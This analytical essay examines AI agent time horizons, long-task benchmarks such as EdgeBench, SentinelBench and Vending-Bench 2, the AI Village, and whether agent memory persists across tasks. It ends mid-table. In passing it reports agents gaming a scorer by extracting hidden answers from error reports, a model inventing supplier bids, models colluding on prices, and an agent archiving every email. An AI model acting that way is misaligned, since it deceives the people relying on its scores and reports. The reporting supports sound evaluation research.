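The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the new model scored 41.3% at high effort, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

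The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months appears to reflect progress on realistic work. Because the set of projects is fixed, users can't affect the score by changing what they delegate. But the best model still fell short of the professional standard on most projects. Each project is also a separate assignment, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent could serve the same client for a year and remember the client's preferences.

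### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the internal data should change how people read METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success based on benchmarks with those based on companies' internal data. For the benchmark horizons, Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results, into METR-style horizons. For the same models, these are 33 times as long as the horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one implied by Google's. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, overshoots the two companies' figures by factors of 111 and 114.

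Naam puts the best model's converted horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That works out to internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The percentages that OpenAI published lead to a similar answer. Take the two-to-four-hour band as 2.8 hours and the four-to-eight-hour band as 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, which are one doubling apart. In October the odds of unaided success were 0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85 in the shorter band and 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54 in the longer one, so the doubling multiplied them by 0.63. An 80% chance needs odds of 4. If the same slope holds for shorter tasks, getting from 0.85 to 4 takes

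log(4 / 0.85) / log(1 / 0.63) ≈ 3.4

halvings of task length, and 2.8 hours halved 3.4 times is about 16 minutes. Applying the method to both months gives:

| Implied horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% success | About 51 minutes | About 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Naam also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. The table fits that claim, but because the published percentages are rounded, October's 80% horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 21 minutes, which is too wide a range to determine its growth rate. The 50% horizon, which lies much closer to the data, doubled about every five months. That isn't dramatically slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

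So Naam's criticism is stronger on the length of the horizon than on its growth, at least at 50% success. It is also stronger for anyone who needs reliability, because a company that needs agents to succeed four times in five may have noticed little change since March, even though one that can tolerate failure half the time has seen its agents take on much longer tasks.

### How much of the gap survives the objections

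In an addendum, Naam answers the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that some real tasks are impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Each objection can be roughly tested with public data.

Converting from the ECI adds error, but the gap doesn't depend on the conversion. In its own test, METR put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours, which is about 18 times the 2.2 hours at OpenAI. This comparison is also rough, because OpenAI's researchers may have used a mixture of models in October.

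Converting success rates into time is less reliable for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks are about equally hard for AI whether they take humans two minutes or 30, and both companies' internal horizons lie in this range. If research tasks behave the same way, a tiny improvement could lift OpenAI's horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut Naam's factor from 33 to 13. Errors in METR's human times, which ErnestScribbler found could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, might instead reduce Naam's factor to 14. Either correction would still leave a gap of more than ten times.

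Impossible tasks could matter more. METR's tasks come with the information an agent needs, but a researcher may ask for something that can't work, or forget to mention a password. If a share *q* of tasks is impossible and the agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of the others, the measured success rate is

(1 − *q*)*p*.

If a fifth of the tasks in each band were impossible, the agents' success rates on the feasible ones would be 57.5% and about 44%, instead of 46% and 35%. The 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 44 minutes and the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to about four, and Naam's figure of 33 would fall to about 12. If more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length.

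Nobody has published the share of real requests that lack information or access the agent needs. Anthropic's table of interruptions suggests that such requests are common, since people most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections, and Claude often stopped because a request was vague or it lacked access. A test of unaided success counts these cases against the agent. This is unfair as a measure of a model's ability but correct for predicting what happens when someone leaves an agent alone overnight, because nobody will be there to supply a missing password.

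The choice of tasks can push the internal figures either way. If researchers keep for themselves the work that agents do badly, success rates will be higher on delegated tasks than they would be on the whole job. But an attempt takes a researcher little effort, so people may also delegate tasks they expect agents to fail, and some may be content with a success rate of one in three. OpenAI's staff make many attempts. In October the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices, up 62% from September.

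OpenAI and Google arrived at similar horizons, so a quirk in one company's records is a less likely explanation. Anthropic has released no comparable data, and Naam criticises the company for making METR redact the strongest evidence from its report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of Anthropic's possible lead. Moving from 21% to 41.3% multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6, which on a curve as shallow as OpenAI's equals a horizon a little over four times as long. A lead that large would matter a great deal commercially, but it wouldn't close a 33-fold gap.

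Together, these corrections could reduce Naam's factor to single figures. It would fall to about five if a fifth of tasks were impossible and METR's human times were off by a factor of 2.3, provided both corrections happened to reduce it. Part of the gap is probably real, because the messiness of ordinary work does make agents less reliable. Naam makes the same point, noting that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, and credits METR with trying to correct this in Kinniment and colleagues' November update.

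The internal figures also weaken the case for a large deployment overhang. Agents fail or need help on about two-thirds of half-day tasks, so people who supervise them closely aren't obviously too cautious. They may also have no time to check more work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that coding agents made programming more productive, but that the gains didn't fully carry through to the amount of software the firms produced. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. A firm in that position would gain little from letting its agents run all night, because the extra code would have to wait for review.

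## What experiments show about agents working for days or weeks

A firm would want to know whether an agent left to work overnight is as reliable in the eighth hour as in the first. METR's time horizons for newer models don't fit the simplest assumption, which is that an agent is equally likely to go wrong at every point in a task. If that were true, the time horizons would follow a precise pattern.

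### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then falls with task length in the way radioactivity falls with time. If *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*P*(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

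Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which one failure ruins the whole, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete a two-day task by working for twice as long.

Setting the success rate to 80% gives

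*t*₈₀ = *h* × log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32*h*,

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Later models mostly have lower ratios. The curves fitted in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* imply a ratio of a quarter or less for nine of the ten strongest models in METR's January 2026 suite. The completion rates that OpenAI published in November imply about an eighth.

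A low ratio means that success declines more gradually than Ord's formula predicts, so agents fail more of the short tasks and complete more of the long ones. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data. Hamilton used a more flexible formula, which can be written as

*P*(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

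If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for AI agents, significantly below 1 for every model, and about 0.37 for people. The difference is large for tasks far from the 50% horizon:

| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
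| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon (the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time) is only a twentieth as long under Hamilton's. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are very uncertain.

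### Do agents really become more reliable as they go?

A *k* below 1 does not necessarily mean that agents make fewer mistakes once they settle into a task, because a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. Ord had already noted this in a footnote in 2025.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half the tasks and one hour on the other half, with a constant failure rate in each half. Its overall success rate is 80% for tasks of about 40 minutes and 50% for tasks of about three hours, so the ratio of the two task lengths is 0.22. Most of its successes on long tasks come from the easier half, not from the agent becoming more reliable during a task.

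*Within-task hazards* proves a more general version of this. Any curve of METR's kind with a ratio of a quarter or less could come from tasks with constant failure rates, or even rising ones. Repeated runs of the same task can help because they show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Using such runs, the paper found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task, and some evidence that they rise for nine of the ten strongest models. But when it used only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, it found no evidence of a rise for any of the ten.

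*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, instead of modeling the task as a chain of subtasks. In the simplest version, the chance of success is *h*/(*h* + *t*), where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If this model is right, long tasks are harder from the first minute, and METR's curve can't show whether agents get worse the longer they work.

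*Within-task hazards* looked inside individual runs, testing two small open models on chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times each. When a problem had 24 steps, 697 of the 800 runs got them all right. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step problem, only 573 did. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was about 31 percentage points lower when the problem had 96 steps instead of 48.

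The early steps were identical, so the length of the task made them harder. For Qwen3-8B, most of the loss came from longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens, a tiny fraction of what an agent processes in an hour. However, these models had no tools or feedback, and an agent that can test its work may detect and fix its mistakes.

### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that do get feedback. The ByteDance team assembled 134 tasks, including machine-checked proofs, changes to large programs, scientific data analysis, financial work and games. Human experts put an average of 57.2 hours into each task. Agents get at least 12 hours per task and can run their own tests at any time. They can also submit their work to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden cases and returns a score or a diagnosis. The agents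 worked for about 38,000 hours in total.

The table gives the average scores, out of 100, after different lengths of time:

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

All five models kept improving, but more and more slowly. Opus 4.8 earned 39 points in the first two hours and only 12.3 in the next ten. The averages closely follow the formula

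*S*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + (*m*/*t*)^*b*),

where *M* is the score the model is approaching, *m* is the time it takes to get halfway there, and *b* controls how steeply the score rises. The fit was very close for every model (*R*² of at least 0.997). It remained close in runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of a 12-hour run to within about a point.

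*EdgeBench* explains the S shape by supposing that each partial success makes others possible. For example, a program can be debugged once it runs. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, then speeds up until little remains to be gained. But other S-shaped curves fit the data almost as well, so the fit is only weak evidence for this explanation.

The law also describes only averages. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve sharply. GPT-5.5 spent 12 hours reconstructing the published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal and submitted its work 224 times. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of the submissions raised it by at least a tenth of a point.

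These results are weaker evidence than they seem that agents stay competent, because each score is the agent's *best so far*. An agent that ruined its work in the tenth hour would keep its score from the ninth. An agent's best work can be far better than its typical work. During development of a task based on the game NetHack, one agent made 311 submissions, with a best score of 1,501 and an average of 484. Someone who leaves an agent alone overnight gets the version that exists in the morning, unless a reliable judge has picked a better one. *EdgeBench*'s harness also restarts agents that quit or crash, so the results don't show whether they would have kept going by themselves.

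Three other findings bear more directly on whether long runs are worthwhile:

- **Experience helped.** On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run. The best of six separate two-hour runs, each from scratch, scored 36.1. The benefit of accumulated work therefore outweighed any harm from a long history.
- **Notes didn't fully replace context.** With a context window of a million tokens, Opus 4.8 was 5.8 points ahead of the same model with 200,000 tokens after two hours, and 4.4 points ahead after 12. Both versions could save whatever they liked in files.
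- **Newer models improve faster during a run.** On 18 tasks where all models started at about the same level, the number of points gained in two hours doubled roughly every three months between September 2025 and April 2026.

A long run also gives an agent more time to exploit the scoring system. In one task on fluid flow, an agent used the error reports from more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. The best legitimate submission scored 0.165 out of 1. ByteDance revised or removed the affected tasks, but a firm that scores an agent automatically and lets it run for days could have the same problem.

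### When the agent has to wait

SentinelBench tests waiting, whereas every *EdgeBench* task rewards effort. Maldaner and colleagues built ten imitation websites for activities such as email, share trading and job advertising, and replayed scripted events on them, usually over ten minutes. In 38 of the 100 tasks, the agent only has to notice an event and report it. Another 42 also require some action, such as opening each chat to look for an attachment. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

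At this standard length, too, GPT-5.4's results depended heavily on its waiting tool:

| | Waits for a condition | Sleeps for a fixed time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks | 75% | 68% |
| Noticing only | 92% | 76% |
| Noticing and acting | 50% | 60% |
| Event never happens | 95% | 70% |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 |

The older GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B scored between 46% and 49% with either tool.

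With the fixed timer, agents often slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all, and each sleep was followed by another check of the page. GPT-5.4 also sometimes gave up early. It checked the page, correctly reported to the user that the event had not happened, and stopped instead of continuing to wait. In tasks stretched to 40 minutes, early exits caused most of the failures with this tool.

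The other tool compares the page's text with an earlier copy every second and uses the model to check whether any change meets the condition. Agents that used it were more likely to miss an event entirely. This may be why they did worse on tasks that required action, since an attachment inside an unopened chat may not change anything on the visible page.

Maldaner and colleagues also cite Gaia2, a benchmark of simulated phone apps. GPT-5 completed 42.1% of its tasks overall but none of those that depended on timing. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on the timing tasks, completing 8.5% of them. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones have probably improved. Still, the results show that an agent can be fairly capable overall and very poor at acting at the right time.

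### A year in business

SentinelBench's longest waits last 40 minutes. Vending-Bench 2, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, has an agent run a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries also fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

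In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, although the comparison is rough because Opus 5 was competing with two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Opus 5 also invented bids from suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the three models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

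A simulated year takes less than a year to run, since the simulation can skip the nights. The agent still has to keep track of a year's orders and prices, but if it loses money, the final balance doesn't show whether it forgot a delivery, bargained badly or chose the wrong drinks. The balance doesn't measure honesty either, since Opus 5 set the record despite inventing bids.

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people restocked the machines for a fee. Futurism reports that one agent ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and another acted as chief executive, with $1,000 to start. The business was ruined after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, purchases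 that no memory system would have prevented.

Software teams have gotten more out of long runs, though not necessarily a finished product. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company behind Cursor had used a swarm of agents running GPT-5.2 to build a web browser. The browser was buggy and incomplete, and running hundreds of agents for days or weeks is expensive. GPT-5.2 is now almost a year old, so the bugs are weak evidence of what a swarm could build today.

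### Weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents, each with its own internet-connected computer, share a group chat and pursue goals such as organising a park cleanup or selling merchandise. It has run every weekday since 1 April 2025, and now runs for four hours a day, according to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the first nine months included 19 models and 16 goals, each lasting between 20 and 80 hours. At four hours a day, an 80-hour goal takes four working weeks.

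Many of the failures were failures of judgment. Gemini 3 Pro achieved an empty inbox by archiving every email. While playing chess, it seemed to believe that a human was operating its computer, and that this person was slowing down and needed coffee. In July 2025 the agents were supposed to design a benchmark and test themselves on it. They spent two weeks writing elaborate documentation until someone told them to start testing, and some took their own misclicks for software bugs. (This account comes from a summary on AI Digest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, with a warning that it might contain mistakes.)

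The organisers later repeated one of the first goals, raising money for charity, with newer models. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* reports that the agents raised less than in 2025, although they produced more impressive work, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. People could join the chat and help in 2025 but not in the repeat, when a fundraiser run by AI was also less of a novelty. We don't know how much each change mattered, so we can't say whether the agents had become better or worse at fundraising. But the quality of their output was a poor guide to whether they would reach the goal.

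The models, hours and rules also keep changing in the Village as a whole, so it provides examples of what can go wrong over several weeks but not reliable estimates of how often it does.

### How mistakes last, and what removes them

If an agent makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of its steps, and any such mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A check that catches nine in ten mistakes while the agent can still fix them lowers the rate of uncorrected mistakes to 0.1% and raises the chance of success to about 90%. With that check, the agent could take 1,000 steps before its chance fell to 37%.

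That calculation assumes that the check is independent of the agent. An agent that mistakes its own misclick for a bug will probably make the same mistake when it reviews the work. Both *EdgeBench*'s hidden judge and a test that somebody else wrote have information that the agent lacks.

Restarting with a fresh context can also help, depending on what the agent keeps. In *Within-task hazards*, Qwen3-8B's failure rate in the second half of a 48-step problem fell sharply, to the level of a short task, when the model received that half as a new problem with the correct answer to step 24. But in *EdgeBench*, restarts that discarded everything did worse than one continuous run. The obvious compromise is to discard the transcript and keep only checked results. Neither experiment tested this on agents, and it is often hard to do because real work rarely has a known correct answer halfway through.

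A fresh context can make a mistake in the saved material worse, because the next session sees only the mistaken note and not the transcript, which might have included evidence that the note was wrong. For example, an agent might email a supplier on a Friday, get no answer, and write down that the supplier is closed on Fridays. Every later run may act competently on that note, but because the agent never emails on a Friday again, it never gets the reply that would correct it.

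Other agents can spread the error. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, which draws on the AI Village, warns that something one agent made up can enter the shared documents, where others treat it as fact and base decisions on it. Agents in the Village also leave themselves handoff notes and lists of lessons learned, which can go out of date. GPT-5.4 wrote there that stale information "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later."

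Failures of ability, memory and timing need different remedies. One way to identify a failure of ability is to give the agent the same decision again in a fresh session, with the correct facts and at the right moment. If it still archives every email, the problem is ability, and better notes won't help. If it now decides correctly, the original problem was memory or timing. Osmani describes a typical memory failure, in which an agent reintroduces a bug it fixed nine turns earlier. GPT-5.4's early exits in SentinelBench were timing failures, and a better waiting tool prevented many of them without any change to the model.

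## Will longer tasks make continuity across tasks normal?

If agents can soon spend a month on one assignment, it seems natural to expect that they will also draw on what they did in the previous one. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Agents will complete ever longer tasks.
2. Long tasks outgrow a single session, so the harness has to save state outside the model.
3. The same machinery can carry state from one task to the next.
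4. Retained state makes agents more useful or cheaper.
5. Users and firms will let agents retain it.

If all five are true, cross-task continuity should become the norm.

The premise about longer tasks is well supported for work that a program can check, but less so for ordinary jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results, met Epoch's standard for its own employees. Even if horizons grow as fast as METR's chart suggests, the argument that long tasks lead to lasting agents still depends on the other four premises.

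### What a long task has to save

A month of work won't fit in a context window. Some of today's runs probably don't either. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by testers with early access to the model, describes agents that stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. If that count includes text that the harness resent at every step, the transcript was much shorter. With 1,000 new tokens per cycle, a billion tokens of traffic takes only about 1,400 cycles, since

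1,000 × 1,400 × 1,401 / 2 ≈ 1 billion.

The transcript would then be 1.4 million tokens long. That still exceeds a window of a million tokens, so the harness would have to summarise or store part of the work.

However, all of this happened in one thread. The harness has to save some material outside the context window, but a session can last as long as the task does. The saved material can also be deleted when the task ends. For example, a firm that has its new accounting software may prefer not to keep the agent's notes.

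Long tasks can even increase the number of times an agent starts with no memory of earlier work. Suppose the main agent divides a 167-hour job into 400 pieces of about 25 minutes each and gives each piece to a new subagent. The main agent keeps a list of what is done, but the subagents start with only the information it gives them. METR wouldn't count perfectly divisible work as a month-long task, but most real projects have some parts that divide easily and some that don't.

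### Storing state is easier than choosing it

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, supports the idea that the same machinery can sustain long tasks and carry information between tasks. One agent, OpenCode, stores every message and tool output in a database so that a programmer can resume an interrupted session. The command-line version of Codex also extracts memories from past sessions for use in later ones.

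Developers don't always give agents memory that lasts across tasks. Five of the agents in the comparison, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, treat every task as independent. Five others, all command-line tools for interactive programming, keep some memory because remembering a project's conventions and past decisions is directly useful in that work. The difference comes from what the tools are for, and longer tasks wouldn't remove it. Several of the agents without memory load standing instructions written by a user, so they don't always start blank.

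An agent that carries state between tasks also has to choose what to keep at the end of a task, before anyone knows what the next one will be. It doesn't have this problem during a task, because the objective helps it decide what to write down.

### Does saved state pay for itself?

Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CoReMem*, studied that choice with a series of programming tasks in the same repository, where each task starts from the code that the previous ones left behind. They define the value of a memory *m* by its effect on the next task:

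value of *m* = average outcome with *m* − average outcome without memory.

The outcome can be success or the number of steps or tokens. Agents without memory still inherited the changed code, so the comparison shows only what notes add beyond the code.

The researchers tried four existing kinds of memory: the full history, extracted facts, a guidebook to the repository, and general strategies. Some helped agents solve more tasks, but every kind used more tokens than it saved, counting the tokens needed to produce the memory.

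The researchers then divided the record of a finished task into seven parts and removed one at a time. The next task took more steps when they removed the commands or the code that the agent had read. Removing the agent's written reasoning added no steps and saved tokens. The next agent evidently benefits from knowing where to look and what to run, but gains little from its predecessor's reasoning. A memory built on this principle used 6% of the text and kept the full median saving in steps.

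The researchers also trained a 27-billion-parameter model to use these notes. Its success rate was 25.7%, compared with 21.0% for the untrained model without memory, and it used 17% fewer steps and 11% fewer tokens. Some of that gain may come from the training itself.

Memory helped less in *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026), which analysed 8,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. Agents with any of three memory systems scored within 0.4 percentage points of agents without memory, a smaller difference than that between repeated runs of the agents without memory. According to an AI judge, most of the memory entries agents received were irrelevant, and agents ignored between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones. When agents acted on an entry, it helped far more often than it misled them, but 23.2% of the runs in which memory helped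 at some point still failed.

Giving an agent more of its history isn't enough to make it better at later tasks. In *REM* (2026), agents with summaries or transcripts of earlier runs solved 22 to 24 of 99 coding tasks, compared with 23 for agents without memory. Even a transcript that the researchers knew to be relevant did not raise the success rate. It shortened the average run from 70 steps to 50 but increased cost-weighted token use from 452,000 to 768,000 per task. A more selective memory solved 27.6% of the tasks, against 24.9% without memory, and cost less. The improvement appeared in all three repetitions but was not statistically significant.

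Saved state looks most valuable when the same job comes up repeatedly. The system in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) turned 24 company data files into interactive reports with particular colours and layouts, and then did the same with new data. The table gives the average number of tokens per repeated report, and what they would cost at Claude Opus 5.5's list prices without caching:

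| | No memory | Full history | Selected memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input tokens | 2,100 | 18,700 | 3,400 |
| Output tokens | 8,200 | 9,600 | 4,100 |
| Cost at Opus 5.5 prices | 17 cents | 27 cents | 10 cents |

The completion rate was also highest with selected memory, but it was lower with the full history than with no memory. However, each task ran only once under each condition.

*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) illustrates the danger of that. It tested whether reminding an agent of its last finding *within* a task helped, using a small Gemma 4 model. The reminder seemed to help on the first 48 tasks, where the agent solved 29 with it and 25 without. Over all 98 tasks, the agent solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without. About one in five tasks had a different outcome when repeated with nothing changed, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 12 percentage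 points or more. The gains in *CoReMem* and *REM* are much smaller than that.

These results suggest that retained state helps when tasks are similar and someone has chosen carefully what to keep. The similarity can be loose, since *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents also benefited from memories of other kinds of programming. General lessons transferred better than raw records, whose details could distract the agent.

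Storage costs almost nothing. *Agent Memory* (2026) projects that systems holding a million tokens of history for each of 100,000 users would need between 0.7 and 6.2 terabytes, or 7 to 62 megabytes per user. Having a model process and organise the memory is the expensive part. In some designs, that cost grows faster than the history, because each new entry triggers work on a larger store.

### Reasons to start fresh, and who decides

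Starting each session blank has advantages that a benchmark of task success won't measure. The agent can't act on an outdated note from an earlier session. A law firm that represents two competing companies can be more confident that information from one won't reach the other. An auditor can reconstruct a run from its prompt, files and transcript, without also tracing notes from months of earlier work. When an agent uses saved state, Ding and colleagues say its developers also have to ask whether each item is still current, came from a trustworthy source and belongs to the current user and task.

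Many recurring jobs need little memory of earlier runs. Actively AI, one of the companies in Anthropic's announcement of scheduled agents, uses them to refresh answers for sales teams. Yesterday's answer to "Which customers should I contact today?" may not help the agent answer it today, and could be a nuisance.

The final premise, that users and firms will permit continuity, can therefore hold for some kinds of state but not others. A bank might let an agent remember the format of a report for years but refuse to let it keep access to payments overnight. In Zhu and Cai's review, the evidence that agents can operate more tools was much stronger than the evidence that people can verify and correct what agents do with them. They recommend that organisations expand what agents may do only when they have evidence that they can limit the agent's authority, detect failures and recover safely. A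 firm that follows this advice could keep permissions narrow long after its agents could do more.

But users often permit something by leaving a setting alone. OpenAI's dots are on by default for Enterprise customers, so those firms must act to prevent continuity. Defaults like this could lead agents to keep harmless preferences across tasks almost everywhere, while lasting authority over money or customer records remains uncommon.

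### When one assignment contains many tasks

A defender of the five-premise argument can reply that a month-long assignment already contains what used to be many tasks. Suppose the furniture shop tells its mailbox agent to handle every late delivery in December. If 200 orders are late, the agent will deal with 200 customers within that one task and carry state from one to the next, so the clerk's correction on order 12 may change what happens to order 150.

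By METR's standard, this is still a short task done 200 times. Under Dou and colleagues' definition, the orders are separate tasks in one long-lived setting if how the agent handles one order can affect another. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, and that goals may change as people work on a project.

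So an agent can acquire a good deal of continuity without officially starting a second task. This is a serious objection to treating long tasks and lasting agents as unrelated. But it doesn't show that longer tasks will make continuity across tasks normal, because the shop could still delete the notes on 1 January, or give each order to a new subagent with no memory of earlier ones.

A more informative question is how long saved state lasts before someone resets it, and how many people or decisions it affects in the meantime. The December assignment affects many people for a short time, while a chatbot that has remembered for two years that its user likes short answers affects only that user.

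### Continuity without longer tasks

Continuity could spread even if time horizons stopped growing. The mailbox agent needs only a time horizon of a few minutes, plus notes and a timer. Better memory software, cheaper models and more products that turn continuity on by default could each lead to more such agents without enabling any of them to do longer tasks.

*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) documents one researcher's agent system over 306 days. By 2 December 2026, its memory contained 1,627 files, up from 502 in May. The main agent's record included 15,220 messages in the user's role and 51,093 from the model, an average of about 3.4 replies per incoming message. This looks more like ten months of fairly short exchanges than one enormous task, though the average could hide some long runs. The case shows that such use is possible, but a single researcher's setup can't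 show how common it is.

### Working out the dates

METR's figures do allow a rough estimate of when agents might complete month-long and year-long tasks. If a time horizon starts at *h* hours and doubles every *D* months, it reaches *H* hours after

*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

months. From a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, a work month of 167 hours is about 2.06 doublings away. That takes 7.4 months at the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports from METR's latest update, or 14.4 months at the seven-month pace of METR's original study.

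For real use, three hours is a reasonable starting point, since OpenAI's internal figures imply a 50% horizon of between about two and four hours. The table applies the formula to both starting points:

| Starting horizon | Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 hours (METR's tests) | Work month (167 hours) | 7 months: mid-2027 | 14 months: early 2028 |
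| 40 hours (METR's tests) | Work year (2,000 hours) | 20 months: mid-2028 | 40 months: early 2030 |
| 3 hours (real use) | Work month (167 hours) | 21 months: August 2028 | 41 months: spring 2030 |
| 3 hours (real use) | Work year (2,000 hours) | 34 months: September 2029 | 66 months: spring 2032 |

The two starting points differ by a factor of 13, but using the lower one delays each date by only about 13 months at the faster pace and 26 months at the slower one. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October. If that continued, the horizon in real use would reach one work month in spring 2029.

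All these dates are for a 50% chance of success. A firm that needs 80% would start from OpenAI's internal horizon of about 16 minutes. It would wait 33 months for that horizon to reach a work month at the faster pace, or 65 months at the slower one.

The dates could also move for other reasons. ErnestScribbler identified a possible error in METR's human times that would shift the dates by four to eight months, depending on the pace. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may not get harder for AI at the same steady rate. METR will struggle to check this directly. Lee points out that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At the same rate, a 2,000-hour task would cost $100,000 and take a year.

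The dates in the table are not forecasts for continuity, because the formula leaves out memory, permission and what happens to the notes after a task. Chatbots could remember preferences when time horizons were still a few minutes, and a firm in 2030 could use a model capable of a year's work but still give it a blank session every night. METR's starting figure also describes the best models in a test, while what is normal depends on the agents people use.

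### Normal by what measure?

"The norm" could mean that most *users* have an agent with continuity, or that most *runs* depend on state from earlier tasks. It could also mean that such runs account for most *tokens* or most *agent hours*, the total time agents spend working. The answer can be very different depending on which measure is used.

Imagine a firm with 1,000 employees, each of whom uses one kind of agent. In one week, the firm records the following:

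| Kind of agent | State from earlier tasks? | Users | Runs | Tokens | Agent hours |
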